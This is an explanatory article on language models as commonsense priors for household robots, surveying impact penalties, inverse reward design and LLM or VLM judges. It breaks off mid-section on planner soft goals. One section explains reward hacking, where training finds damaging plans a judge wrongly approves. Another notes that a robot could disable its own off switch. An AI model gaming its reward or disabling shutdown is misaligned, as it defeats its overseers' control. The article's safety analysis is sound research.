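# Language models as a source of default conduct for robots without personal feedback

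## What is a commonsense prior, and when does a robot need one?

A commonsense prior is a robot's default judgement of what is appropriate, taken from a pretrained model before the robot has any evidence about the people it serves. The idea comes from household robotics, where instructions are short and don't mention many of the things in a home. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, which contains much information about how people ordinarily treat one another's belongings. The proposal is to use this information to fill in what an instruction leaves out.

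*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to tidy a desk with a meticulously built Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone, but the instruction "tidy the desk" doesn't rule out taking it apart and putting the bricks in a box. On a literal reading, that might even be the better job, since it leaves the desk emptier.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated everyday tasks for testing robots, deliberately includes this ambiguity. In each scenario, the robot can reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a rule that the instruction omits. For instance, it can cross the road at the crosswalk or walk straight through the traffic. *NormAct* scores the goal and the rule separately and evaluates the whole sequence of actions, so a robot that achieves its goal by pushing in front of a queue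 still fails on the rule. Norm compliance here means the share of trials in which the robot's chosen actions respect the rule that applies.

### Objectives, rewards and feedback

Engineers would traditionally put the information about the Lego car into the robot's objective, which is what its designers have set it to achieve. An objective can be an instruction in words, but in much of robotics it is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and the robot's software searches for behaviour with a high score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as r: Ξ → ℝ, where Ξ is the set of trajectories (complete courses of movement) and ℝ the real numbers. In their example, a robot crosses a small grid with a rug in it, and the reward consists of three weights: one for avoiding the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal.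 Without the two rug weights, the robot will cross the rug with dirty wheels whenever that is the shorter way.

Choosing such weights by hand is difficult, so researchers try to learn them from people. A person can demonstrate how to do the task well, compare two trajectories and pick the better one, or correct the robot by pushing its arm off its path. Jeon and colleagues also treat switching the robot off as evidence, since it suggests that whatever the robot was about to do was bad. They even count the state of a room, since shoes lined up at the entrance show that somebody took the trouble to line them up. Such evidence is personalised feedback when it shows what a particular person wants. Most of it takes that person's time, and the robot has to act without it until some is available.

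An owner would struggle to write a list of instructions long enough to cover every household task and object. The survey for *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a benchmark for household robots, asked 1,461 people in the United States which of about 2,000 activities, drawn from time-use studies and how-to articles, they wanted robots to do. Their answers ranged from cleaning chores to cooking large feasts. *A Culture of Clutter*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes a count of household objects from *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century*, a study of 32 families by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. One home had 2,260 visible possessions in two bedrooms and a living room, not counting whatever lay in drawers or behind other things.

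General rules might shorten the list only slightly. For *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five older adults about which household tasks they would hand to a robot and under what conditions. Capturing their answers as explicit rules would have taken an average of 76.5 rules per person for every 100 scenarios, which is not far from deciding case by case. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), whose robot *TidyBot* puts away objects from the floor, call it "tedious and impractical" to have a person name a place for every object.

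The list may also be impossible to finish, however much effort goes into it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete until a hurricane wipes out the crop. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, foresight takes effort, and some conditions are hard to describe clearly or check later. Designers of reward functions face the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard errors in rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about language models themselves.

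People work under incomplete contracts all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone hired to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that pays per box and never mentions vases. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom add an implied term about breakages. A robot with the equivalent reward function has no implied terms, so they conclude that it will need some way to predict what a community would consider wrong. A prior taken from a language model is one candidate. It may be cruder than what they had in mind, since they warn against building in any fixed set of values. The boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred.

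### Norms, preferences and facts

A robot unsure whether to take apart the Lego car could be missing different kinds of information. It may not know the norm, the shared expectation about acceptable conduct in that situation, which here is roughly that people shouldn't take apart someone else's finished work. It may know the norm but not the owner's preference, since this owner might be bored with the car and want the bricks back. Or it may not know a fact about the scene, such as whether the object half hidden behind a bag is a thousand-piece model or a toddler's toy.

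People's preferences vary where no norm applies. Wu and colleagues point out that one person keeps shirts in a drawer, another on a shelf and a third hanging in a closet. Patel and Chernova interviewed one person who was happy for a robot to mix the batter for a birthday cake, trusting it to follow a recipe, and another who refused because they were particular about cooking. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. There is no norm for who should mix the batter, so any single default, however sensible, will be wrong for one of those two people.

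A commonsense prior therefore bears directly only on norms, though the same model also carries information about the owner's preferences and the state of the room. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) credits language models with sensible expectations about "typical" human preferences, and a model trained on text will contain the fact that plates are usually in kitchens. But this information supports only guesses about a particular owner or room. In Kwon and colleagues' account, the language model could reason that the car should be put away if it is a toy and left on display if somebody built it. The prior supplies that conditional, but the robot has to look to find out which half applies.

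Norms and preferences are harder to tell apart in practice than in these definitions. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a preference belongs to an individual, while a norm is a durable pattern in a group that does not reduce to what its members separately want. They add that what looks like a preference often comes from anticipating how others would react. Wu and colleagues trace the proper place of household objects to both cultural norms and individual taste. So for a given object, it can be unclear whether a robot is missing a norm or a preference.

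### The models involved

A language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and continues or answers the text it is given. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LaMPP*, define it as a probability distribution over strings, meaning it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Kwon and colleagues describe it more simply, as a function that takes a string and returns a string. The probabilities contain information that a single returned answer does not.

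A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Robots need a model like this because a text-only language model cannot take an image of the desk as input. A VLM can identify a sports car on the desk, and perhaps recognize that it is made of Lego.

The planner chooses the sequence of actions the robot will carry out. In NormAct, it takes the robot's first-person view, the stated goal, any hint about norms and the available actions, and outputs a sequence of those actions. The same model serves as both VLM and planner. In the 2023 system, a language model picks an option in words and hand-written routines move the arm. In either case, the prior matters only if it affects the planner's output. If a robot's language model correctly answers that finished models should stay intact, but its plan dismantles the car, the robot has not behaved appropriately.

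### The formal sense of "prior"

The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the probability that one gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Let θ be a candidate account of what people want, for example "finished models stay on display". Let c be the context, meaning the instruction and what the robot has observed of the scene, and let D be the personalised feedback received so far. Then

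p(θ | c, D) ∝ p(θ | c) · p(D | θ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the account θ given everything the robot has to go on. The prior p(θ | c) is its probability given the context alone. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a person who wanted θ would have given that feedback. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": one multiplies the two terms for every candidate θ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. (Strictly, the likelihood depends on the scene as well, since nobody corrects a robot about a car that is not there. The formula leaves this out for simplicity.)

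Research on reward learning has mostly focused on the likelihood. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, a person chooses among options with a probability proportional to exp(β · r), where r is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option corresponds to and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues' formula also includes a prior over rewards, which a language model could supply.

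Li and colleagues show one way to get a prior from a language model. They prompt the model with a statement, such as that a certain room contains a certain object, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "plausible" and "implausible" as the continuation. They then rescale these scores to use as the prior. They applied the method to labelling images, finding objects in a house and recognising activities in video, and θ in their equations stands for the parameters of a predictive model. Using the method to estimate what people want is a further and less secure step, because a person's preferences are harder to check than whether a bathroom has a shower curtain.

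Without feedback, D is empty and the likelihood is the same for every θ, so the robot acts on p(θ | c) alone. In the textbook version, it picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the candidate accounts and weighted by their probability. Suppose the language model gives 0.6 to "finished models stay on display" and 0.4 to "everything goes back in its box". The robot should still strongly favour leaving the car out, because putting it away later would take a minute, while rebuilding it after a mistaken dismantling may take an afternoon.

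Most systems ask the model for a judgement and act on the answer, without computing this distribution. Kwon and colleagues give the language model a description of the scene and a multiple-choice question about each object. For the sports car, the options are to leave it as it is, put a fallen model back on its stand, arrange a remote-controlled car neatly with its controller and cable, leave a collectible in its packaging, or reattach loose parts. The model chose to leave it. Dismantling was not an option, so this question was easier than the story that opens the paper. The answer also comes without a probability, so the robot cannot tell a judgement held at 0.6 from one held at 0.99, and it cannot weigh minutes against afternoons.

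In this work, "prior" usually means a default that later evidence may override, with no calculation of how much evidence that takes, but there are exceptions. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses spoken and physical corrections to make a Bayesian update of reward weights. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a changing set of candidate goals in plain language and has a language model judge which goal in each pair is likelier given the conversation. The win rates rank the goals but are not quite probabilities that a goal is the right one. A simpler variant in the same paper just prompts for the likeliest goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also uses plain prompting, as a baseline that takes the user's stated preferences and the valid actions as input and has no internal belief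 about goals.

### Two claims for the prior

Kwon and colleagues claim that commonsense behaviour can be "an effective prior over robot behavior when personalized feedback is not present". They also claim that when feedback is present, a good prior can reduce how much people have to specify.

The 2023 experiments mainly address the claim about absent feedback, by comparing the robot's choices with what a majority of annotators thought appropriate. This claim is most plausible when the robot's objective doesn't specify what to do, people broadly agree on what is right, and asking would bother the owner more than the answer would help. These are the conditions under which a robot needs a commonsense prior. Kwon and colleagues concede that these conditions don't always hold, and that sometimes the robot should ask.

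The claim about saving feedback is harder to establish, and the paper offers little direct evidence for it. Its one study with personal information covered eight questions and measured whether the information improved the answers, not how much less of it a robot with a good prior would need. The formula gives the claim some support, but only if the prior already puts most of its weight on what the owner wants, in which case a single correction may be enough. If the prior puts almost no weight there, the owner has to supply more evidence than a robot with a uniform prior would need. If it puts zero weight there, no amount of evidence from the owner can change that.

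## How else could a robot avoid unwanted actions it was never told about?

AI safety researchers were working on this problem before language models could help with it. They usually call such an unwanted action a side effect, meaning a change the robot causes that its stated objective neither requires nor forbids. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, describe a chore as a change people want in their house. Most other possible changes to the house are bad, and a robot whose reward function leaves them out gets the same reward whether or not it causes them.

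Four proposals from this research need no language model. Each uses a different source for the missing information: what the robot's actions make impossible, the present state of the room, the circumstances in which the designer wrote the reward, or the norms of the community.

### Penalising impact

A designer can charge the robot for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every time step:

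r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, d measures how far the next state deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation. They illustrate this with a vase in the robot's shortest path and an omelette it has to make. Going around the vase takes only a little longer, so a modest penalty is enough to make the robot avoid it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the large reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

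Their measure of deviation is relative reachability. Let R(x; y) stand for how easily the robot can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the robot is already there, and otherwise shrinks by a constant factor for every step of the quickest route. The penalty is then

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

where S is the set of all states. For every state s, the formula takes the amount by which s has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, and it averages these losses. A cruder penalty would consider only whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. But that penalty hits its maximum at the first irreversible action, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking another ninety-nine.

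The robot's behavior depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With this baseline, the robot took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. Another option is the state that would have resulted if the robot had never acted. In a second simulation, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With this second baseline, the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

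Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid both problems with a stepwise baseline: at each step, they compare the robot's action with doing nothing at that step only. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it. Turner and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which need not have anything to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the robot could go on to collect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing:

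PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ sets how cautious the robot is.

The auxiliary rewards can even be random. Damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares, as few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. The full method passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, while relative reachability in its original form failed two. They attribute the difference to the full method's stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains in ability as well as losses, both of which relative reachability could also adopt. A penalty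 on losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its own off switch, because doing so increases its ability.

Both penalties have practical limits. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable beyond gridworlds. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. In their example, a robot is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash, so the robot would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

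*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) raises a more serious objection for household robots. It argues that impact penalties count every irreversible effect, including those that people want. The robot still makes the omelette only because somebody gave it a large reward for doing so. If nobody states how much a wanted change is worth, the penalty can't distinguish it from damage.

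### Reading preferences from the room

Shah and colleagues start from the fact that people have usually lived in a house for some time before the robot arrives. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, people have probably been walking around it, which suggests that they care about it.

To calculate how strong this evidence is, the robot needs the probability of the present state s₀ given a reward function with weights θ. It did not see what the resident, whom they call Alice, did before it arrived. It therefore considers every past τ, meaning every sequence of states and actions, that could have ended in s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

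p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over all τ that end in s₀

The probability of one past is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The probability of each step is the chance that Alice would choose that action if her reward function were θ, times the chance that the action would lead to the next state. As in Jeon and colleagues' model, the better an action is for Alice, the more likely she is to choose it.

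Suppose there are two equally short routes across the room, and one would break the vase. If Alice is indifferent to vases, she takes each route half the time, and the chance that the vase survives ten crossings is about 0.001. If she cares a lot about vases, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase is therefore about a thousand times more likely if her reward function penalises breaking it. The room contains little evidence about whether she likes walking on the carpet, since it would look the same either way.

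The algorithm finds the weights that best explain the present state and adds them to the stated reward. In the simulated room, the robot reached the door without breaking the vase, although its instructions never mentioned vases. In another test, it also recognised a side effect that Alice would want. A toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running. One battery was already gone and the train was working, so the robot inferred that using up batteries was fine and delivered another one. A robot using relative reachability avoided the same action as a side effect, and the train stopped.

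The method cannot infer Alice's wishes about an object she had no opportunity to damage. When the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When Shah and colleagues assumed instead that she could have started anywhere in the room, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it again. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reports the same behaviour for a later version of the algorithm in these rooms.

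In the 2019 version, the robot also has to know how its environment works, which features of it might matter and how long Alice has been acting there. If it assumes too short a time, almost any reward function could explain the room. If it assumes too long a time, it may underestimate what she wants done. For example, two apples in a basket suggest that Alice is keen to harvest if she has had a few minutes, but indifferent if she has had all day. The inferred weights also tend to favour keeping things as they are, which conflicts with any instruction to change something. Shah and colleagues add the inferred weights to those from the instruction and leave better ways of resolving the conflict to future work.

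### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the person who wrote the reward function. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the deployed robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. Her reward function is a proxy reward, a score used in place of the one she cares about, and its value for lava is meaningless.

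They propose that the robot should treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote down, w* the weights she really wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

where ξ is the course of movement that the robot would follow in M̃ if it used w̃, φ(ξ) lists the features of that movement, such as the time spent on grass, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. In words, a designer is likely to write a proxy that leads to truly good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that she needs to know the true reward only implicitly. Multiplying by a prior P(w*) and rescaling gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

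Since M̃ contained no lava, a true reward that severely punishes lava explains her choice of proxy just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the outset. If it then maximised its expected reward, this uncertainty would make no difference, because the result is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it prepare for the worst instead:

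ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w · φ(ξ)

The robot draws a sample of plausible weights w, scores each possible route by the weights that make it look worst, and takes the route with the best of these scores. Picking the worst weights separately at every step worked better. In simple maps, where the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The robot could also avoid lava with only raw sensor readings and no lava feature. It did worse when the designer had based her reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

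Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this caution would also make the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold." They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the stated reward is correct in the environment where the designer tested it, so it can't correct a mistake that was already there.

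### Implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the missing information in the implied terms that a community adds to its contracts, which both sides rely on. In their example, an employer can leave vases out of a box carrier's contract because he expects her to work out the rule about them herself. She can expect that the contract won't require anything unreasonable, such as finishing the job after he has locked her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the ability to work out these terms as common sense about which actions a society will punish or condemn.

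A robot with the same ability would count the community's likely disapproval against an action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set out a research agenda and give no algorithm, but a simple version of their idea would be

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − c · P(the community would judge a wrongful in s)

where c is the cost of a violation. This is the closest that any of the four proposals comes to a theoretical case for a commonsense prior, because it makes the robot's behaviour depend directly on a prediction about shared norms. Impact penalties and inverse reward design avoid the need for such a prediction by being cautious, and Shah and colleagues' method infers what one household wants.

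The argument shows that a robot needs some predictor of this kind, but not that a language model is a good one. People can also rely on lawyers and courts to settle what a contract implies when that is hard to predict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need similar institutions. A language model's training objective also has gaps because, according to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, there are far too many possible input-output pairs to specify the right reward for each.

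### The Lego car and the banana

Kwon and colleagues' robot left the Lego car alone and threw a browning, half-eaten banana in the trash. The original papers on the other methods used gridworlds, so applying those methods to this desk means reasoning from their formulas. Suppose the stated reward gives the robot k points for each object it clears from the desk. Clearing the car means taking it apart and boxing the bricks, and clearing the banana means throwing it away for good. With this reward alone, the robot clears both.

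With an impact penalty, the robot clears an object only if k is greater than β times the penalty. It can get both objects right only if the penalty is larger for the car than for the banana. The simplest description of the desk has four states: the car is either intact or in pieces, and the banana is either there or gone. If the robot can't rebuild the car, taking it apart puts two of these states permanently out of reach, and so does throwing away the banana. The penalties are equal, so the robot clears both objects or neither, whatever the value of β.

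If the robot can rebuild the car, relative reachability may rank the two actions in the wrong order. The version that ignores how long a route takes gives no penalty for dismantling the car but still penalizes the loss of the banana, which can't be recovered. The version that counts time avoids this if rebuilding is slow. But at the discount of 0.99 per step that Krakovna and colleagues used, a state 1,000 steps away has a reachability of about 0.00004, so the two penalties are about equal again. Listing many half-dismantled states of the car could break the tie, but the result would then depend on how finely somebody had described each object. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them and learning the weights from human feedback. This would work, but those weights are the information the robot was missing.

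Attainable utility preservation with random auxiliary rewards doesn't favour either object on average. Turner and colleagues suggest training the robot on relevant tasks first. For example, a robot that has learned to handle vases is then penalised for damaging them. An auxiliary reward for displaying finished models would protect the car in the same way, if the designer thought to include one.

Shah and colleagues' method works well for the car, because a finished brick model is very unlikely to exist unless somebody built it and nobody took it apart. The banana is harder because it has turned brown, so Alice has had many chances to throw it away and hasn't taken them. The robot may leave the banana if it infers that she likes having it there, but if it infers that she doesn't mind either way, the points for tidying will lead it to throw the banana away. The same goes for every dirty mug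 on the desk. An untidy desk is difficult for this method because the request to tidy it implies that Alice doesn't want it as it is.

The outcome under inverse reward design depends on what the designer considered when testing the robot. If she tested it only on pens and paper, it will leave both the car and the banana alone, so the banana will keep rotting. If her tests included leftover food but no models like the car, the robot will clear away the banana and leave the car intact. If they included such models and her reward still favoured clearing them, the robot will follow the reward and take the car apart. It therefore needs a record of what the designer considered, and in practice probably also the chance to ask her.

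Under the contract approach, the robot gets both cases right if it predicts that people would condemn dismantling the car and wouldn't object to throwing away the banana. Of the four proposals, this one handles them most naturally, but only because it assumes the robot can already make these predictions.

### Combining the methods with a language model

A language model can rank the car above the banana without any record of the designer's tests or Alice's habits, whereas the formulas include this ranking only if somebody adds it.

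However, each formula states an objective that researchers can analyse before building anything. Turner and colleagues show, for instance, that if the episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, the penalty for that last step equals SCALE. With a task reward of 1, the goal is then worth 1 − λ, so a robot with λ above 1 will never finish the task. They also prove that the learning procedure converges. When a robot in these experiments takes the sushi off the belt, researchers can trace the mistake to the baseline and replace it. A language model's one-word answer about the car gives them much less information about the cause of a mistake. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further by adjusting λ while the system is running, which provides guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

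The two approaches can work together, because most of the formulas have a place for outside information. A language model could suggest the weights on states for relative reachability or the auxiliary rewards for attainable utility preservation. Shah and colleagues note that a prior over Alice's reward weights is easy to add, and they used a generic bell curve. In inverse reward design, the prior P(w*) determines whatever the designer's tests leave open. If the prior made it very unlikely that the pot of gold is harmful and very likely that lava is, the robot could approach the gold and still avoid the lava. *Calibrating Conservatism* extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions, and a language model's ratings could in principle be one of them. Researchers could still analyse how the robot acts on the language model's numbers, but they would need separate evidence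 that the numbers are right.

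## How does a model's judgement become robot behaviour?

A language model produces text, or probabilities of text, while a robot needs commands for its motors. Researchers have connected the two in four main ways. The model can score the robot's possible next actions, provide the judgements the robot learns from, add goals to a planner, or check proposed actions against written rules. The multiple-choice question about the Lego car was a simple form of scoring. The choice of method matters because a misjudgement that causes one bad action in one system can train the robot to keep behaving badly in another.

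### Scoring the next action

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system in which a language model chose what a kitchen robot did next. The input is an instruction, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", and a fixed list of skills. A skill is a short behaviour the robot has already learned, such as picking up a sponge, and has a description in words. A language model that answers freely might suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot can't operate one.

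SayCan restricts the model to the list. For each skill, it takes the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of a plan. A separate network estimates, from what the robot currently observes, the chance that the skill would succeed. The robot performs the skill with the highest product of the two:

π* = argmax_π p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here i is the instruction, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, s is the current state and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. If a failed skill contributes nothing, the product is proportional to the probability that the skill moves the task forward. The system then adds the chosen skill to the text of the plan and repeats until "done" has the highest score.

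Suppose the robot is standing by the spill with no sponge in view. With invented numbers, three of its skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

If the robot chose actions by the language model's score alone, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying that score by each action's chance of success makes the robot look for a sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises.

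Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. Some instructions required a default assumption about what people want. When somebody said they had just worked out and asked for a drink and a snack, the robot brought water and an apple.

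The language model caused 65% of the errors, and the estimates of success the other 35%. On long tasks, the model often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", but did better when it wrote a short explanation before scoring. This was a 2022 model. Even then, replacing a weaker language model with a stronger one cut the share of wrong plans from 30% to 16%.

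The formula allows ease to outweigh appropriateness, and better models won't fix this. Suppose the Lego car has fallen over. The language model gives 0.6 to "put the car back on its stand" and 0.2 to "drop the car in the toy box". The robot is clumsy, so its chances of success are 0.2 for the stand and 0.9 for the box. The products are 0.12 and 0.18, so the robot drops the car in the box, although the language model scored the stand three times as high. A designer could discard skills with low language scores before multiplying, but would then have to choose the cut-off.

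The raters judged whether a plan would achieve the instruction, so the 84% also does not measure norm compliance. It contains little information about anything the instruction left out.

### Learning from the model's verdicts

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, use the language model earlier, while the robot or program is still learning. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and gradually shifts towards whatever earned it a reward. The language model provides that reward. Its prompt joins four pieces of text: a description of the task (ρ₁), the user's aim (ρ₂), an account of what the program just did (ρ₃) and a question about whether this met the aim (ρ₄). The reward is then

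r = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄))

where g turns a "yes" into 1 and a "no" into 0. The user states the aim once, in a phrase or a few examples. The output of the whole process is a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation, and the finished policy no longer needs the language model.

The experiments used games and negotiations, not robots. In one, two players divided up books, hats and balls, and the user wanted a negotiator with a certain style, such as stubborn or competitive. GPT-3's judgements were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a conventional classifier trained on the same three examples. The negotiators trained on GPT-3's judgements showed the requested style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for those trained on the true reward.

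An accurate judge doesn't guarantee a good policy. For the "versatile" style, GPT-3 and the classifier were about equally accurate, but the negotiator trained with the classifier learned much less. The classifier had output "no" 96% of the time, which was often correct but gave the negotiator almost nothing to learn from.

Errors can also come from the description of what happened. Kwon, Xie and colleagues wrote programs by hand to turn each game into text. A similar program for a tidying robot might list only the objects still on the desk. If the robot took the Lego car apart and boxed the bricks, the program would describe a clear desk, and the language model would approve an outcome it might have rejected given a fuller description.

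A vision-language model can judge images directly. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, start from recordings of a robot arm attempting a task. They pick two short clips at random and send Gemini, Google's VLM, three frames from each. Gemini first describes and compares the clips, and a second query turns its answer into a preference. The policy learns straight from these preferences, without a reward function in between. If Gemini prefers clip σ₁ to clip σ₂, training reduces the quantity

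−log [ exp(S(σ₁)) / (exp(S(σ₁)) + exp(λ · S(σ₂))) ], with S(σ) = α · Σₜ γᵗ · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α, γ and λ are constants, and S(σ) is high when the policy π would probably take the actions aₜ shown in the clip when in states sₜ. The policy therefore becomes more likely to act as in the clip Gemini preferred and less likely to act as in the other.

On four simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 70% of the time on average. The same training with an oracle's labels reached 78%, and plain imitation of the recordings reached 52%. Gemini's labels were nearly as good as the oracle's for opening a drawer (85% against 87%) but much worse for sweeping a puck into a hole (66% against 84%). These tasks all measure skill. To teach appropriate conduct, the prompt would also have to ask Gemini how the robot treated everything around it, and three frames could easily leave out the moment when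 the arm knocked over a cup.

#### Why training can exploit a judge

A language model that is good enough to judge a single plan may not be good enough to train a policy. In a single query it only assesses a plan that someone else produced, whereas in training its judgements also determine which plans the policy learns to produce.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to clear the desk, 900 of which damage the car, and the judge wrongly approves 1% of the damaging ones. If the robot proposes one damaging plan at random, the judge will reject it 99 times out of 100. But training tries many plans and reinforces those that earn a reward, so it can find the nine damaging plans that the judge approves. If the reward also favours speed and one of those nine is the fastest approved plan, the policy will tend to adopt it.

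More generally, let r(ξ) be the true worth of some behaviour ξ and ε(ξ) the judge's error, so that the judge's score is

r̂(ξ) = r(ξ) + ε(ξ)

Training searches for the ξ with the highest r̂, which may be a good behaviour or one the judge overrates. The harder the search, the more overrated behaviours it finds. This is called reward hacking, and it is the problem of proxy rewards again, with a language model's judgement as the proxy. Asking the judge several times doesn't help much if its errors are systematic. For example, a VLM that can't see the back of the car will approve a plan that breaks it, however many times it is asked.

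Luu and colleagues' method limits this danger because the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings that Gemini labels beforehand, so it can't try out new behaviour to find what Gemini wrongly approves. It can still learn from wrong labels. Luu and colleagues expect some, since VLMs hallucinate, and they randomly switch off parts of the network during training to keep it from fitting those labels too closely. This should work better against scattered errors than against a mistake that Gemini makes consistently.

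### Adding goals to a planner

Classical planners predate language models by decades. A designer describes the starting state, the goal and the available actions, including the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. The planner then searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the description is correct, so is the plan, but the plan accounts only for what somebody has written down.

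Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a beer from the refrigerator. The goal is that the beer is open and on the table. A standard planner, Fast Downward, produced seven steps:

1. Pick up the bottle opener from the table.
2. Move to the refrigerator.
3. Open the refrigerator.
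4. Pick up the beer.
5. Move to the table.
6. Open the bottle.
7. Put the beer on the table.

The planner left the refrigerator door open, although it had an action for closing it. The goal didn't include a closed door and no later step depended on one, so closing it would only have made the plan longer. A language model that planned the same task added the missing step right after the robot picked up the beer, bringing the plan to eight steps.

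The designer can pass this suggestion back to the planner as a soft goal, meaning a condition that earns some reward but isn't compulsory. If each step costs 1 and a closed door earns w, the planner maximises

U = w · [door closed at the end] − number of steps

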